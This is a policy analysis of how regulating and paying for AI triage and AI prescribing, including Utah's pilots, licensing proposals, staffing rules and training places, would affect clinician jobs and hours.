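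An acne service returns to full review by doctors after a severe adverse event. If the service were issuing 10,000 prescriptions a week by then, checking 10% of them for two minutes each would take less than one full-time doctor, while checking all of them would take about eight. This safeguard works only if the company can find those doctors at short notice, which is a reason for a health system not to cut doctors' posts as soon as software makes it possible.

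### Licensing software as a practitioner

Utah's waivers are temporary, so lawmakers will eventually have to decide whether licensing law should cover AI. U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), a House bill, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if both the state and the FDA authorised the software. The bill hadn't changed the law by July 2026, when Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) noted that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions.

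Utah's AI office has asked the licensing board to help it assess four permanent arrangements:

- Collaborative practice, in which AI works under a physician's oversight.
- A licence modelled on a physician's, with an FDA evaluation in place of medical school, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division.
- A clinical trial framework, in which evidence from monitored trials decides what the software may do.
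- Oversight throughout the software's life, with checks for bias, adverse outcomes and declining performance.

The choice between collaborative practice and a full licence resembles the one states faced over nurse practitioners (NPs). Under collaborative practice, the cost of every contact still includes a doctor's time, as it did for NPs under physician oversight. A full licence removes that cost. Unlike the supply of NPs, licensed software could expand almost immediately. A full licence would therefore do more than any other policy to help AI triage replace clinicians, but it would also do the most for places that have no clinicians.

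The FDA's rules, as written, favour software that supports clinicians. Since 2016 federal law has exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, provided they can check its reasoning for themselves. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. But the FDA can choose not to enforce its rules, and the Associated Press reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes the result as a regulatory vacuum between state and federal government. Utah's AI office says its agreements leave the FDA's authority intact.

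Other states may follow Utah. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created similar schemes for waiving rules, according to the health law firm Hooper Lundy. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, with waivers of up to ten years. A ten-year waiver would be much like a permanent licence, because by the time it expired clinics would have hired and trained staff around the software.

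### Paying practices to keep their clinicians

Paying for results, as Medicare's ACCESS model does, rewards a company for controlling a patient's blood pressure even if it uses almost no clinician time. A payer that wants practices to keep their clinicians has to pay separately for keeping them.

In the invented practice with five doctors and 10,000 patients, owners paid by capitation gained $240,000 a year from AI triage if one doctor left, and lost $40,000 if all five stayed and gave longer visits. For the owners to do equally well either way, the payer would have to add $280,000 a year on condition that the practice kept five doctors. That is one doctor's salary, or $28 per patient on top of the existing $200. If the payer supplied the software free, as the NHS will in its app, the owners would no longer lose $40,000 by keeping everyone, but they would still gain $280,000 by cutting a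 post.

An insurer could instead share what it saves. In the fee-for-service version of the example, an insurer with its own tool gained $560,000 and the practice lost $400,000. The insurer could cover the practice's loss and still keep $160,000. But if the contract set no condition on staffing, the owners could accept the money, let a doctor go and save another $280,000. American accountable care contracts already share savings with providers, usually without such a condition.

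England's reimbursement scheme shows that practices will hire staff if someone else pays for them. But appointments grew much less than staff numbers, so a payer that funds posts should also check what patients get from them.

Patient fees discourage new use, but they also deter people for whom the software would have replaced a visit. In the earlier example, a new contact with AI triage cost clinicians five minutes, while one that replaced a visit saved them ten. Suppose a fee deterred 100 such contacts:

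- If 45 of them had been replacing visits, as in Sweden, the fee would add 175 minutes of work.
- If only 12 had been, as in the American insurance claims, it would save 320 minutes.

The fee saves time only if fewer than a third of the contacts it deters would have replaced a visit. It also deters poorer patients most, and people are bad at judging which contacts are worthwhile. In the RAND experiment, families who had to pay cut back on effective care about as much as on less effective care. A payer could refund the fee whenever the software refers someone to a clinician, but a person with chest pain would still have to decide whether to risk the money.

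### Guarantees of a clinician

A right to reach a human raises the share of patients that AI passes on to clinicians. Patients in Utah's pilots can ask for a person at any time without giving a reason. The state's AI office says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients to doctors, but this is hard to reconcile with Nolla's prices. Nolla must offer a free consultation with a doctor at any hour. A 15-minute consultation costs about $34 in the doctor's salary, which is nearly the price of seven months of Nolla's cheapest subscription.

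California has a weaker version of this right. Since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that send patients clinical messages written by generative AI have had to label them and explain how to contact a person. Messages that a licensed clinician has read first are exempt. The law sets no deadline for reaching that person, so a clinic can comply and still keep the patient waiting.

The guarantee takes more of clinicians' time if many people use it. In the earlier example, AI triage that replaced 45 visits in every 100 contacts and referred 20 patients saved clinicians 175 minutes. If 12 more patients asked for a 15-minute visit, they would use up that saving. Those visits might still be a good use of clinicians' time, since patients who insist on seeing a person may know something the software didn't ask about.

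Staffing minimums directly protect clinicians' jobs. California has required minimum numbers of nurses in its hospitals since 2004, and general wards must now have at least one nurse for every five patients. Hospitals that had employed few nurses hired more, but studies disagree about whether patients did better.

A similar rule for primary care could backfire. If the invented practice had to keep one doctor for every 2,000 patients, it couldn't use AI triage to drop a doctor or take on another 2,500 patients. Those were its only profitable uses of the software under capitation, so it wouldn't buy it unless someone else paid. In a county with one doctor for 5,000 people, the clinic couldn't comply with the rule. Staffing minimums therefore suit places that have enough clinicians but might lose them.

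Some states have laws against presenting software as a clinician. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that a licensed clinician is giving the advice, and Oregon doesn't allow software to use nursing titles such as "registered nurse". These laws cost little and don't directly change anyone's working hours. They might lower the substitution share a little if people who know they are talking to software are more likely to see a clinician as well.

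In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though therapists can still use it for administrative work. Utah instead requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts how they use personal information. The Illinois law may protect therapists' work from companies that sell AI therapy, but it doesn't provide therapists to people who have none, and those people can still use a general chatbot. Most Utah counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, so a ban there would do little to get people human care.

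### Keeping training places

A government that is unsure whether AI will make some doctors unnecessary should consider which mistake would cost more. Suppose that training a doctor who turns out not to be needed wastes one unit of money, while failing to train one who is needed costs three, in temporary staff and delayed care. If p is the probability that AI makes the doctor unnecessary, the expected cost of training is p and the expected cost of not training is 3(1 − p). Training is cheaper if p is below 75%. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%.

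Training too few doctors is probably worse than training too many, because a health service can shed surplus doctors through attrition much faster than it can train missing ones. A health service could therefore keep its training places until AI triage had measurably saved clinician hours for several years, and then cut them gradually. This would cost money if AI improved quickly, and some new doctors might not find jobs. Training places also don't help patients unless someone funds posts for the graduates.

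In *Producing Health*, a report for the US health department, Mulligan also warns against planning a workforce around one forecast, and gives Hinton's advice about radiologists as an example. He worries that a single national payer could turn such a mistake into a rule for the whole country, while a medical school's mistake would stay local.

### Making roll-out depend on clinician hours

Utah already collects some of the data needed to judge whether AI saves clinicians' time. Doctronic must report each month how many requests its software accepts and denies, how many of these decisions a doctor reviews, and how often the doctor agrees. The state could calculate the pass-on rate from these reports, and the review time if doctors also recorded how long they spent. It couldn't calculate the substitution share, because the reports don't have to cover what patients would have done without the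 service.

In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state promised to publish findings on workflow and costs as well as safety, but it has left most of those measures to later phases. The state could require evidence on clinician hours before the software moves to lighter review, as it already requires evidence that the software agrees with doctors. That would add little paperwork but would delay any benefit to patients.

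England is studying AI triage while rolling it out in the NHS App. The National Institute for Health and Care Research is funding an evaluation by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe. According to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the researchers will review the literature and the market, interview patients and clinicians, shadow practice staff, and hold workshops on what good AI triage would look like. They expect to finish by the end of January 2027, more than a year before AI triage is due to reach every user of the app.

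The study should help the NHS design the service, and it may reveal work that managers overlook. The researchers note that digital triage has already created hidden work for staff who review, prioritise and route requests. But none of their five core questions is specifically about how many clinician hours AI triage saves or how many patients it passes on. Interviews can explain why a practice feels busier, but they can't measure a 5% change in how much its doctors work.

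NHS England could test whether the tool saves clinicians' hours before relying on those savings to set recruitment targets. If 40 practices volunteered, it could draw lots to choose 20 that would get the tool a year before the others. Those 20 would have about 10,000 patients each, which would cover the 200,000 people NHS England plans to reach in the first twelve months. Researchers would compare clinician minutes by profession, the pass-on rate, waiting times and hospital visits. ESTEEM, the trial of telephone triage, used 42 practices, so the scale is realistic. The drawbacks are that half of the practices would wait a year for the tool and all of them would have to record their time.

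### The case for deregulation

Clinicians' organisations support many of these protections, and their members' incomes depend partly on keeping the work. The older studies of NP laws found that physicians earned less once NPs could practise independently, though the newer ones did not. Rules that keep doctors in charge can therefore also keep care expensive.

Mulligan argues that the supply of care depends less on the number of clinicians than on how much they can do within the limits set by licensing, supervision and paperwork. He wants governments to loosen those limits, train more people where there are bottlenecks, and let new kinds of service compete. Uniform rules burden small practices most because they have no legal or compliance department. Practices with fewer than 20 employees earned about 40% of physician-office revenue in 2002 and 18% in 2022. Requirements to log hours or report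 on AI could add to the burden on small practices.

His strongest point is that the hours formula leaves out patients' time. He cites an estimate that Americans and their companions spend the equivalent of 207 million 40-hour weeks a year travelling to outpatient visits, waiting and receiving care. If AI triage spared a patient a three-hour trip but took two more minutes of a doctor's time than it saved, most people would consider that worthwhile.

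Mandatory review also takes time that doctors could spend with patients. If doctors spent two minutes reviewing each of a million AI contacts, they would use about 33,000 hours, enough for 133,000 visits of 15 minutes. The review would need to prevent a lot of harm to justify that time.

Mulligan's evidence of scarcity is weaker. He reports that the number of primary care physicians per Medicare enrollee fell by about 26% between 2000 and 2023. Enrolment rose from about 40 million to 66 million over that period as the population aged, so his figure implies that the number of primary care physicians grew by roughly 22%. Older people need more care, but the lower ratio doesn't show that regulation shrank the profession.

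Mulligan also uses radiology to argue that AI often complements doctors, but radiologists kept their work under rules that usually require a doctor's signature, so this is weak evidence for removing such rules. More fundamentally, he counts software as part of the supply of care. A reform could therefore pass his test by giving patients more care, and might benefit many of them, even if it reduced the number of clinicians.

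The income argument also applies to some tasks more than others. A doctor paid by the visit usually earns nothing for approving a refill, so losing that task doesn't reduce the doctor's income, but losing the patient's check-up does. The Utah board's members have a professional interest in the outcome, but they may still be right that some patients need that visit.

### If AI mostly replaces clinicians, or mostly adds to their work

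| Lever | What it changes | If AI triage is mostly a substitute | If it is mostly a complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review every contact | More review time | Keeps some posts, mainly for checking software | Uses hours that patients need |
| Software gets its own licence | Less review time | Speeds up the loss of posts | Frees doctors for other patients |
| Payment tied to keeping staff | More posts | Gives patients the freed hours | Pays for posts that practices would keep anyway |
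| Patient fees | Less new use | Send some patients back to clinicians | Reduce extra work but may hide illness |
| Right to reach a human | Higher pass-on rate | Protects people who would get only software | Adds to already busy clinicians' work |
| Staffing minimums | More posts | Prevent cuts but may deter adoption | Have little effect except where staff are scarce |
| Keeping training places | More clinicians years later | Risks training people who can't find jobs | Helps to prevent a shortage |
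| Publishing clinician hours | Nothing directly | Reveals cuts early | Shows where to hire |

Requiring clinicians to review AI triage decisions is a poor long-term way to protect clinicians. If AI triage replaces clinicians, the jobs that mandatory review preserves consist largely of approving software's decisions. If AI triage adds to the supply of clinicians, mandatory review takes doctors away from waiting patients. Tying payment to staffing keeps clinicians with patients, but the payer gives up most of the money it hoped to save.

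A government that can't yet tell whether AI triage is adding to its supply of clinicians or replacing them could begin by publishing clinician hours and keeping its training places, since it can reverse both decisions fairly quickly. It could also guarantee that patients reach a human within a fixed time, with a longer limit where clinicians are scarce. Staffing minimums make more sense once the figures show that practices are cutting posts while patients still wait. Fully licensing the software is harder to reverse, because clinics may have closed or lost their staff by the time a state wants to withdraw the licence.
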